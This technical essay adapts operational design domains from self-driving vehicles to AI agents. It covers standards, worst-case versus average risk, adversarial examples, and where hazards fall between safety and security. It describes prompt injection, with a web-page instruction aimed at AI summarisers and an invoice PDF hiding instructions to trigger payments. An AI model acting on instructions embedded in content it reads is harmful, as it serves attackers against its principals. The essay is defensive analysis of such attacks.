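# Operational design domains for AI agents when the environment contains attackers

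## What an operational design domain is, and what an AI agent meets in its environment

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of specified conditions in which an automated system should function. The term comes from driving automation. A company that builds a self-driving shuttle writes down the roads, weather, hours and speeds it built the shuttle for, and operators, insurers and regulators use that description to decide where the shuttle may run. An AI agent, meaning a language model that reads content and acts through software tools with some independence, can also have an ODD, made up of tasks, tools, file formats and classes of data. Unlike the rain a shuttle drives through, an email an agent reads may have been written by someone who wants the agent to misbehave.

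### Definitions

Most later definitions follow SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering society's vocabulary for driving automation. *J3016* defines the domain as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is specifically designed to work. These include, but are not limited to, restrictions on place, environment and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to work only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

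ISO (2022) gives a shorter definition in its standard 21448, which deals with driving functions that cause harm without any fault (a different standard covers attacks on vehicles). ISO adds in a note that "designed" here means "specified". On that reading, a domain is the maker's written statement, and it can be wrong. A system may fail in conditions that its domain permits, or work well in conditions that it leaves out.

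Usage differs on whether an operational design domain (ODD) is a set of conditions or a specification of them. The introduction to ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), describes the domain as the conditions in which a system *can* drive safely, but a later clause treats it as a specification. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) criticizes this kind of loose usage and proposes using "ODD" for the region in which engineers designed the system to operate safely and "ODD specification" for the finite list of statements that defines that region. Anyone judging a domain needs to distinguish what the document says from how the system actually performs.

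The list consists of attributes. An attribute is one listed condition with its permitted values, such as rainfall up to a certain rate. Shakeri gives each attribute $A$ a data type $\mathcal{D}(A)$, the set of values it can take, and writes a statement as $A \bowtie d$, where $d$ is one of those values and $\bowtie$ is a relation such as $=$ or $<$. All the combinations of values together form a space, $\mathcal{D}_1 \times \mathcal{D}_2 \times \dots \times \mathcal{D}_n$, and the domain is the part of that space in which every statement is true. Shakeri's example has three statements:

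- road type = motorway
- pedestrians present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

The English version of the same example allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h, which includes a car doing exactly 60, but the formula excludes that car. This slip is trivial in a toy example, but it shows why people use the notation. The notation also shows a limit of the method, because two situations that differ only in a property nobody listed are the same point in the space.

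### What a vehicle's domain looks like

ISO 34503 supplies a taxonomy of attributes that a developer can pick from, divided into three top-level groups. Scenery elements are things that stay in one place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A drawbridge counts as scenery because it stays in one place even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself.

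The British forerunner of that standard is *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). BSI, the British standards body, has since reissued it as a guide to the ISO text. It includes a filled-in example, the domain of an off-road trial that the Capri project ran at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Five of the example's attributes are enough to show what such a domain looks like.

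| Group | Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Type of drivable area | Space shared with pedestrians and cyclists; no public roads |
| Scenery | Surface condition | Wet, or with shallow snow or standing water; no ice or flooding |
| Environment | Wind | Up to 15 m/s |
| Environment | Rainfall | Up to 10 mm/h |
| Dynamic elements | Other users of the space | Vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorised traffic |

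Numbers like these need a stated method of measurement. Khastgir requires anyone who gives a rainfall limit to state the period and area over which they average the rainfall, because rain at the vehicle's exact location can be much heavier than the average.

ISO 34503 also has rules for reading such a list, and they also apply to software. A broad attribute includes everything beneath it. If the domain permits rain without giving a limit, it permits a cloudburst, so the developer of a system that can handle only light rain has to specify less than 2.5 mm/h. Everything inside a named zone also belongs to the domain unless the developer expressly excludes it. Attributes can depend on each other too. For example, a vehicle might have a limit of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain.

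The domains that regulators approve are often much less detailed than the taxonomy allows. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists Mercedes-Benz's domain as freeways in four metropolitan areas and two interstate routes, in daytime, at 40 miles an hour, excluding flooded highways, snowstorms and heavy smoke, dust or fog. Waymo's domain in the same list covers all hours, speeds and weather, so geography is the only real restriction. According to the law firm Sidley, a draft United Nations technical regulation would formally require manufacturers to describe a domain's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. The United Nations (2026) has also put a draft regulation on the approval of automated vehicles before governments; it counts as adopted unless enough of them object within six months.

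ISO 34503 has a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions in the place where people will deploy the system. ISO concedes that in all practical cases the written operational design domain will not cover every attribute or occurrence found there. A developer therefore has to plan for what happens when the system meets conditions that the written domain doesn't cover.

### Leaving the domain

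A domain exit happens when the conditions around a system stop falling within its domain. The system has to keep comparing those conditions with the written domain so that it can notice an approaching exit early enough to act before it happens.

A system does not always leave its domain when one of the domain's conditions briefly fails. SAE describes a highway feature whose domain requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are faded for a short stretch, the car keeps going by using a digital map or following the car in front. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system asks the person at the wheel to take over. SAE leaves it to the system to determine when a change of conditions calls for a response. Under ISO 34503, the developer can instead write the tolerance into the domain itself, for instance up to two minutes of heavy rain. An outsider can check a written tolerance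 more easily than a judgement the system makes while driving.

What happens when a vehicle leaves its domain depends on how much of the driving the system does. SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the system drives but a person must be ready to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks that person to intervene. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. Level 5 has no domain limits, so the vehicle cannot leave its domain. ISO 34503 adds the option of a degraded mode, in which the vehicle keeps driving with reduced capability.

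A minimal risk condition is the state a system moves to when it cannot complete its task and needs to reduce risk. SAE describes it as a stable, stopped vehicle, which may halt in its lane or pull off the road first, depending on the circumstances. ISO 21448 allows any vehicle state that reduces the risk. This definition suits software better, because "stopped" has no obvious meaning for a program, and a program that halts between two steps can leave a record half written. SAE also notes that a vehicle may be outside its domain for a time while it moves to this state, so the procedure for getting there has to work in conditions the rest of the system was not designed for.

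### What an agent reads

A language model takes text and produces a continuation. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it take actions. The program gives the model a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format, such as a request to open a particular file. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text, and gives the text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches some limit.

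A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow, usually the company that deploys it and the user who gives it work. Much of the text the agent reads during a task comes from other people. It reads web pages, emails and files, as well as search results, database entries and the output of other programs returned by its tools. While a vehicle's environment consists of objects and weather that its sensors measure, an agent's environment is largely text, which includes requests.

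Instructions and data reach the model in the same stream. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are short pieces of words, and puts them in a single sequence. Developers insert markers to show where their own instructions end and a tool result begins, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to follow text in the developer's part of the sequence than text in a tool result. This tendency can be strong, but it is learned, and no mechanism in the model guarantees it. An ordinary language model has no separate channel for data, whereas a programmer can send a database the command and the values separately, so that a customer's name can never turn into a command.

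A developer also cannot simply forbid an agent to act on what it reads. For example, a user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the program's manual, which neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote.

Prompt injection is text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about baking bread, and the page's owner has added a line telling AI assistants to finish their summaries with a fact about penguins. If the summary ends with one, the injection has worked, even though the user did not ask for it and the page's owner is not a principal. Nothing has broken down in the ordinary sense, since the software ran correctly, the page loaded, and the model responded fluently to the text it was given.

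### The invoice agent

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to process the 10,000 supplier invoices it receives each month, or roughly 480 each working day. The agent opens a supplier's email, reads the attached invoice, looks up the purchase order the invoice refers to, and compares the goods, quantities and prices. If they match, it prepares a payment. The agent's principals are the company and its accounts staff. The suppliers are not principals, although they write most of what the agent reads.

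The company has given the agent a domain with seven attributes.

| Attribute | Permitted values | Example of something outside |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Matching supplier invoices to purchase orders and preparing payments | Negotiating a discount |
| Tools | Mailbox reader, purchase-order lookup, payment preparation | A web browser |
| Sender | Addresses on the list of approved suppliers | An unknown address |
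| Format | PDF | A spreadsheet |
| Language | English | An invoice in Polish |
| Data class | Internal | A file marked confidential |
| Amount | Under 5,000 euros | An invoice for 5,000 euros exactly |

All seven statements must be true. This domain is reasonably good because it is short, an accountant could understand it, and ordinary software can check several of the rows without the model. The rules for reading a vehicle's domain also apply here. "PDF" without further detail includes every PDF, just as "rain" includes every cloudburst, and no row restricts what text an invoice may contain.

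The language row has the same problem as faded lane lines, because an invoice can be partly in English. An English invoice from a supplier in Munich will have a German street address and perhaps a line of German small print at the bottom. The company could let the agent decide how much German is too much, or it could write down a tolerance, such as requiring the item lines and payment terms to be in English.

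Other exits are straightforward. If an approved supplier sends an invoice for 7,200 euros, the agent should prepare no payment, leave the purchase order unchanged, and put the invoice in a queue for a clerk. This is its minimal risk condition, and it causes the company little more than a delay and some extra work for the clerk. The case is slightly harder if the agent has already prepared a payment for 4,800 euros when a corrected invoice arrives with a higher total. Stopping would leave the old payment in place, so the agent, or the program around it, has to withdraw the payment before passing the invoice to the clerk.

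## Finding where a domain description assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the system

The nonadversarial assumption is that nobody changes the environment to make the system fail. People who write domain descriptions almost never write this assumption down, so an auditor can't find it by searching the text and has to infer it from how the writers chose attributes, assigned probabilities, collected test cases and modelled other people.

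### Attributes, past data and fixed patterns

Waymo's California domain is a good first example because it restricts little besides geography. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's utilities regulator, describes the version that the DMV approved in November 2025. Apart from the map, its one fixed restriction is that it excludes roads with widespread snow or ice. Nothing in it concerns what other people may be trying to do, although the state's definition of a domain ends with "other domain constraints", which leaves room for such a restriction. In the weather entry, which comes closest, Waymo explains that its cars tend to slow down in fog and rain, which helps them respond to surrounding traffic that typically slows down too. This description of drivers' habits is probably true of most traffic in fog, but it doesn't cover a driver who is staging a collision for the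 insurance money.

It helps to ask who sets the value of each attribute. Nobody sets some attributes, such as rainfall. In the invoice agent's domain, the company sets the task and the tools, and its staff decide which files count as internal. The suppliers set the other four: sender, format, language and amount. If the domain includes invoices "under 5,000 euros", a supplier can send one for 4,999 euros every time, even though ordinary business would produce a spread of amounts.

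The assumption can also enter through the data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build a domain from records of past operation instead of asking experts to write one. Each recorded situation $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 at that situation and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into a single score,

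$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

and a new situation $x$ is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold with recorded situations that they had held back, so that the domain wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of legitimate ones.

This method is a sensible way to describe the conditions an aircraft has flown in. But its limit on wrongful exclusions holds for the future only if new situations arise in the same way as the recorded ones, and an attacker's inputs do not. The limit also doesn't cover wrongful admissions, which are the errors an attacker wants. The method does require known examples of outside conditions to score below the threshold, but those examples can't include an attack that nobody has recorded.

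Models of other people raise a similar problem. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) takes ten patterns of crossing behaviour from the empirical literature. For instance, pedestrians are more likely to start crossing when a vehicle stops farther from the crosswalk, and in dense traffic they tend to cross lane by lane. Simulated pedestrians with these habits can expose many ordinary failures. They are less informative about what people will do after a year of learning how one company's cars react.

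### Probabilities over the domain

The assumption that nobody is trying to defeat the system is easiest to see when a domain description assigns a probability to every situation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) does this for automatic trains that have to detect obstacles. The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties, such as signals, weather and track curvature. The ontology divides the domain into classes of situations, and each class gets a probability. Testers draw cases according to those probabilities, so the test contains common and rare situations in realistic proportions.

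The proportions of cases in a test set affect the measured accuracy. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, and one who reverses the numbers will measure 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, roughly three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock concludes that a test set must represent the place where people will use the system.

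That conclusion is right as long as nobody chooses the pictures to cause mistakes. An attacker who can choose only the species will send dogs, and accuracy will fall to 85%. If the attacker can choose the individual picture, they will find one picture of a dog that the classifier gets wrong and send it repeatedly, and accuracy will fall to zero. The domain permits all of these pictures because each one shows a dog.

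One of the report's examples also shows this assumption directly. Wiesbrock argues that one failed test does not prove a system defective, and that one error in 10,000 cases may well be acceptable. The example is a classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon. The paper cited for it, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, is about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model get them wrong. Wiesbrock therefore treats a failure that an attacker built as a statistical outlier.

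Two later modelling choices have the same effect. Within a class such as "fast", the method draws the exact value uniformly, assuming the classes are narrow enough that the system fails equally often throughout each one. An attacker would look for values within the class where the system fails more often. In the worked example, the cars that cross the railway move at constant speeds over set intervals, without reacting to the train. Wiesbrock calls this a simplification and suggests a more realistic model in which drivers slow down near a crossing. That model would describe ordinary driving more accurately, but it would still leave out drivers who are trying to defeat the system.

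The report moves away from averages in one place. Suppose the rules allow a train to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. A system that missed light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million would roughly meet the limit on average if the two groups were equally common. Wiesbrock rejects this and requires the limit to hold for each group separately. Whether the system passes then depends on the worst group, however rare that group is. Planning for an attacker goes much further, because the outcome then depends on the worst single input.

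This doesn't make the method a bad one for trains. A representative sample is the right kind of evidence for fog, because fog does not change in response to a camera's weak spots.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Wiesbrock defines risk in the usual way, as the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability. Risk ratings in vehicle safety standards likewise depend partly on how often a situation occurs. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of situation $s$ in the domain $D$, and let $h(s)$ be the harm the system does in it, which is zero if the system behaves correctly. The expected harm per run is then

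$$R_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{s \in D} p(s)\, h(s).$$

An attacker does not draw situations from $p$. If $A$ is the set of situations that the attacker can bring about, the worst case is

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \max_{s \in A} h(s).$$

The second formula doesn't include the probabilities, so a situation that almost never arises by accident can determine its result, even though it adds almost nothing to the first. Real attackers have limited time and may miss the worst situation, so $R_{\text{worst}}$ is an upper limit on the harm they cause per run. Most systems also receive a mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs from attackers. If an attacker supplies a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, the expected harm per run is at most $(1-\varepsilon)R_{\text{avg}} + \varepsilon R_{\text{worst}}$.

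Now suppose the company tests its invoice agent on 3 million ordinary invoices and finds no wrong payment. One of the formulas that Wiesbrock gives for such tests is a confidence interval whose width depends on the observed failure rate. With no failures the width is zero, which would suggest that the company knows the rate exactly. A better calculation asks how high the true failure rate $p$ could be without making such a clean result implausible. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. Setting that chance to 5% gives

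$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For $n$ = 3 million, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about one in a million.

At 10,000 invoices a month, the company would take 25 years to receive 3 million, so the testers would have to generate most of them themselves. Another of Wiesbrock's formulas gives about 32 million runs if the true rate is half of one in a million and the company wants at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

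At one failure in a million and 10,000 invoices a month, the company should expect one wrong payment by chance in a little over eight years. Since the agent handles only invoices under 5,000 euros, the expected loss is at most 50 euros a month, which most accounts departments would gladly accept.

The figure applies to invoices drawn in the same way as the test invoices. An approved supplier might find a PDF that makes the agent prepare a payment it should refuse. That supplier, or anyone else who gets the file, could then send it again with a new invoice number, so every run on that file is at risk. Twenty such invoices in a month could cost the company nearly 100,000 euros, although they make up only 0.2% of its mail. The 3 million clean runs would still be genuine, but ordinary suppliers don't write instructions to an AI agent into their invoices, so even a far larger sample of ordinary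 invoices could contain no such file.

A language model's output can vary between runs on the same input, so a malicious file may work on some runs and fail on others. This variation is a weak protection if the attacker can repeat the attempt. If a file succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%. To measure how often real attacks on agents succeed, testers have to attack the agents.

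### How near the nearest failure can be

Finding a one-in-a-million failure by trying ordinary invoices at random would take about a million attempts. Attackers don't search at random, and for image classifiers there is a geometric reason they may not have to search far.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with an image $x_0$ that a classifier labels correctly. They add Gaussian noise, which changes every number in the image by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, and they call the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong $\mu$. Let $E$ be the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the ordinary straight-line distance from the original image to the nearest of them is

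$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse is negative when $\mu$ is below one half, so the distance is positive.

The formula holds because a linear classifier has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it, and that component is a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. It reaches a boundary at distance $d$ with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$. Setting this probability equal to $\mu$ and solving for $d$ gives the formula.

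Ford and colleagues give an example with small colour images, each made up of 3,072 numbers. With $\sigma = 0.1$ noise, a typical noisy copy is $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$ from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of those copies wrong, its nearest error is only 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, almost all of them harmless, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one that leads to the nearest error. The gap depends on the number of dimensions, and in three dimensions a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error.

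Making the classifier more reliable helps less than one might hope. By the same formula, cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the nearest error, to about 0.48.

The equation is exact only for linear classifiers, and neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested its predictions on several networks trained on two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found the noise level at which each network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error with an algorithm that changes the image step by step. Most test images lay close to the predicted line. The largest deviation came from a network trained on adversarial examples, whose errors were farther away than predicted. Single images can also differ a lot from the prediction. For one picture of a panda, the equation predicted a distance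 of 0.246 to the nearest error with a particular wrong label. The search found an error with that label at 0.189 and one with a different label at 0.024.

The paper's second theorem holds for any classifier, linear or not, but concerns a different distance, the one from each noisy copy of an image to that copy's nearest error. If the error rate in the noise is $\mu$, below one half, the median of these distances is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that among all error sets with the same probability, the one with a flat boundary has the fewest points near it. A flat boundary therefore gives the largest possible median distance, which is the best case for the defender. The theorem does not limit the distance from the clean image to its nearest error, and attackers usually start from the clean image.

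Both results assume that the noise is Gaussian and that a noisy copy has the same correct label as the original. The broader pattern also has a known exception, so resistance to small deliberate changes does not guarantee accuracy in noise. A network for handwritten digits that was trained to resist such changes did resist them, but at one noise level it was 78% accurate, against 97% for an ordinary network.

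The formula cannot be applied to the invoice agent, because an invoice is text and there is no agreed way to add Gaussian noise to text. But the work gives auditors good evidence against treating a low error rate under random disturbance as a safety margin. Someone who writes an attribute such as "image noise up to level $\sigma$" is thinking of random noise, but the attribute also covers much smaller changes that an attacker has chosen carefully.

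### Three grades of environment

The assumption that nobody is trying to defeat the system doesn't fully hold for vehicles either. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars at crosswalks as a game of chicken. Each prefers the other to give way, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. With human drivers, pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. A car that reliably stops removes that reason for caution, and Millard-Ball concludes in a summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that people will be able to cross with impunity.

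The argument holds only if the car has enough distance to see the pedestrian and brake. Pedestrians also have to know which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes, and that is hard while self-driving and human-driven cars share the road. In HERE's interview *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, Millard-Ball called the analysis "certainly not a prediction".

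Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 people make 20 crossings each in front of a real self-driving vehicle. The vehicle followed a strategy from game theory in which it usually yields but keeps some chance of driving on, so that pedestrians have a reason to yield too. The pedestrians' behaviour fitted the model closely, with almost nobody yielding at four metres and almost everybody yielding by the time a collision was near. In moments when the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian eventually went first 57% of the time, partly because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close.

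The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and the participants had to take small steps, so nobody had much to fear. In the best fit, a collision was worth only three seconds of a pedestrian's time, and it would be unwise to apply that number to a city street. The three emergency stops that the person riding in the vehicle had to make are more informative. The pedestrians involved all reported that they had been deliberately testing that person, and that they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

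There is less evidence from public roads. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* gives one driver's account of going first at stop signs, even out of turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the company has been making its cars "confidently assertive". The Waymo manager Bindley interviewed attributed the change to busy streets and the disruption passive cars cause, and did not mention people exploiting the cars. Too much caution can also reduce safety. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that when the Waymo made a mistake, it was almost always being too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

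The woman in Austin wants to get through the intersection, and the car's caution helps her, but she is not trying to make the car fail. An auditor needs a category for people like her, between weather and attackers.

| Grade | What drives the conditions | Vehicle | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Causes unrelated to how the system behaves | Fog | A blurred scan |
| Self-interested | People seeking an advantage, with any failure as a side effect | A pedestrian who steps out because the car will stop | A supplier who splits a 7,200-euro invoice into two of 3,600 to avoid the clerk's queue |
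| Hostile | People who want the system to fail | Someone who blocks the car to trap its passenger | Someone who hides an instruction in a PDF |

In the notation above, an indifferent environment has the same $p(s)$ whatever the system does. In a self-interested one, people choose $s$ for their own benefit given how the system behaves, and in a hostile one they choose $s$ to make $h(s)$ large. A defence that works in one of these environments can fail in the next. The strategy that Soni and Fox tested relies on pedestrians who value their time and want to avoid a collision. A person who wants to hold the car in place loses nothing by waiting, so the car's occasional refusal to yield deters them much less.

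Most environments contain all three grades at once, so it works better to grade each attribute separately, by the worst-intentioned person who can plausibly set its value. For a vehicle, the fog is indifferent and the people nearby are mostly self-interested. For the invoice agent, the format attribute has to count as hostile even if every current supplier is honest, because an attacker may take over a supplier's mailbox and send a PDF containing text of their choosing.

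### Drift and adaptation

Engineers already plan for drift, in which $p(s)$ changes over time for reasons unrelated to the system's weaknesses. For example, winters get wetter, a city adds bicycle lanes, or suppliers move to a new invoicing program. Drift can make a system fail more often, but it can just as well shift conditions towards cases the system handles easily.

To correct for drift, the tester measures the new conditions and updates the estimate. Wiesbrock shows how to do this without repeating every test. The tester sorts the old test cases into the ontology's classes, then weights each class by its current probability. If dogs become more common in Germany, the tester can recalculate the classifier's accuracy from the known results for dogs and cats. This works as long as the old cases cover every class that matters and the failure rate within each class stays the same.

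An attacker who adapts breaks that last condition first. An attacker who has found one picture of a dog that the system gets wrong raises the failure rate within the class "dog", while the share of dogs may not change. Likewise, a monitor that tracks how many invoices are in English, or how large they are, could report a normal month while one supplier sends the same malicious file every day. Each correction also changes what the attacker does next, so the updates have to continue. If the company blocks a malicious PDF, its sender has a reason to write a different one.

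Traffic can change both through drift, as when a new bridge brings more cyclists, and through adaptation, as when more cyclists pull out in front of self-driving cars because they have learned that the cars brake. The two could look identical in a month of traffic counts. One way to tell them apart is to change the cars' behaviour in one district but not in a comparable one, and see whether people's behaviour changes only in the first.

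## Deciding whether a hazard belongs to safety or to security engineering

Carmakers usually assign hazards such as fog to one team and attacks to another, and the two teams follow different standards. An auditor who has graded an attribute as hostile therefore has to decide which team should handle it. The decision depends mainly on three standards, for functional safety, safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and cybersecurity. Together they cover broken parts, bad weather and hacked electronics well, but they are less clear about a system that works exactly as built while someone deliberately fools it, which is the normal situation for an AI agent under attack.

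### Why SOTIF is not functional safety

The ISO 26262 series of standards covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) limits the series to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and expressly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it. The malfunction may come from a random hardware failure, such as an overheating chip, or from a systematic failure, such as a programming error in every copy of the software.

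ISO 21448 covers SOTIF, the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a performance limit that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. It does no harm until a triggering condition, some circumstance in the scenario, activates it. In one of ISO's examples, a car on a highway brakes because its braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the system's poor object recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. Because no part is faulty, replacing every part with a new one of the same type would probably not stop the car from braking at that sign again.

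Functional safety, covered by the ISO 26262 series, deals with deviations from intended functionality that is assumed to be safe. SOTIF, covered by ISO 21448, deals with functionality that can be dangerous even when the system does exactly what its makers intended. ISO concedes that one could interpret a functional insufficiency as a systematic fault, but it calls the two standards complementary and holds that insufficiencies need measures of their own. Many people still call SOTIF a branch of functional safety or use the two names interchangeably. The names are similar, and the same ISO subcommittee is responsible for both standards.

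*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that dividing hazards between disciplines forces developers to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. The paper also found no way to validate a safety concept under ISO 26262 when the sensors are noisy, because noise is not a fault.

Still, the mistake can mislead an auditor. A complete ISO 26262 file is good evidence that a camera's electronics are unlikely to fail dangerously, but it is not evidence that the camera can read a sign in low sun. Similarly, a payment program that crashes and sends one payment twice has malfunctioned, but if the invoice agent reads 1,100 euros as 7,100 on a blurred scan, it has a functional insufficiency, because all the software ran as built. Most errors that language models make are of this second type, so ISO 21448 will be more useful to an agent's developer than ISO 26262.

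ISO also includes reasonably foreseeable misuse in SOTIF. In one example, a driver misuses an automated system by switching it on outside its operational design domain, whether or not the car has a positioning component that should prevent this. ISO calls this direct misuse because it can trigger the hazardous behaviour. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car commits indirect misuse, which doesn't cause the car's error but leaves nobody to correct it. A clerk can misuse the invoice agent directly by forwarding it an invoice in Polish, or indirectly by approving its payments without reading them.

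### Where SOTIF ends and cybersecurity begins

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. It also excludes feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A note to its definition of misuse excludes deliberate alterations of the system and use intended to cause harm.

A table in the introduction to ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), assigns the possible causes of a hazardous event to standards. Weather, other road users and passive infrastructure such as signs fall under SOTIF, with some overlap with ISO 26262. Foreseeable misuse, including misuse by other people on the road, also falls under SOTIF. For attacks that exploit the vehicle's security vulnerabilities, the table refers the reader to ISO/SAE 21434.

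ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) starts from an item, which is a component or group of components that performs a vehicle function, such as braking. The item has assets, which are things of value with properties worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, the asset might be the brake controller's software. In a threat scenario, something compromises the software's integrity, and in the resulting damage scenario the car fails to stop for a pedestrian. An attack path is a set of deliberate actions that brings about the threat scenario.

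A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit as part of an attack path. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness broadly, as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and its first example is a missing requirement or specification. ISO 21448 calls much the same thing an insufficiency of specification, so a gap recorded under that name is also a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it.

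The cybersecurity standard is also limited in that it covers one item at a time, and only electrical and electronic systems in vehicles. Engineers may consider external systems such as back-end servers, but these are outside its scope. Its wording on intent is slightly inconsistent. The definition of an attack requires only deliberate actions, while a general clause describes the analysis as a study of what adversaries with malicious intent might do. The difference matters for cases such as a pedestrian who steps in front of a self-driving car to save ten seconds, which is deliberate but not malicious.

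### Six cases

Sorting some examples shows how far these texts go. The table gives the discipline that fits each case best.

| Case | Discipline | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Faded stop sign | SOTIF | None |
| Genuine but misleading sign | SOTIF | None, unless someone has moved the sign |
| Prankster in the road | SOTIF | Whether a prank is feature abuse |
| Malicious sticker on a sign | Cybersecurity | Whether fooling a camera compromises an asset |
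| False satellite positioning signals | Cybersecurity | Whether the attacker has to be aiming at the car |
| Compromised control unit | Cybersecurity | None about the attack itself |

The faded stop sign is easy to classify as a safety hazard. It is passive infrastructure worn by sun and rain, and a camera that misses it has reached a limit of its performance.

A genuine sign can also mislead a car. For example, a 40 km/h sign for an exit road may be visible from the motorway, and a car that applies it to the wrong road will slow down abruptly in fast traffic. ISO gives the related example of an uncommon sign that the system can't handle because the specification omits it. The hazard is harder to classify if someone has moved a genuine sign to the wrong place. The car reads the sign correctly, and a human driver would probably obey it too. Even if the car's trust in signs counts as a weakness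 that the culprit exploited, human drivers share it, and it is hard to see what a cybersecurity team would fix.

A prankster who jumps into the road to make a self-driving car brake is another road user, which points to SOTIF, and braking for people in the road is a basic part of driving. But the prank is deliberate, so an engineer might try to exclude it as feature abuse. It is unclear whether a pedestrian, who isn't using the car, can violate its intended use. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the withdrawn predecessor of the current standard, defined feature abuse more narrowly, as an intentional alteration to the system's operation. A prankster alters nothing, so the prank would have stayed within SOTIF. The 2022 wording gives somewhat more room to exclude it, but keeping it in is the better reading, because the car has to brake well for people in the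 road whatever their reasons.

If the same person blocks the car to trap its passenger, the act is not misuse as ISO defines it, because the person intends harm. The case doesn't fit well under cybersecurity either, since nobody has touched the car's electronics or sent them anything. A team that reads both scopes strictly could leave this person out of both analyses.

Suppose someone sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign so that cars read it as a speed limit sign. The act is deliberate and malicious, and it exploits a weakness in the car's recognition software, so most of the definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 fit. It is less clear whether any asset has lost its integrity, because the attacker hasn't changed a program or a message, and the camera has captured the altered sign accurately. The case fits if the engineers list the recognition result as an asset, but engineers who think of assets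 as software, keys and messages may never list it.

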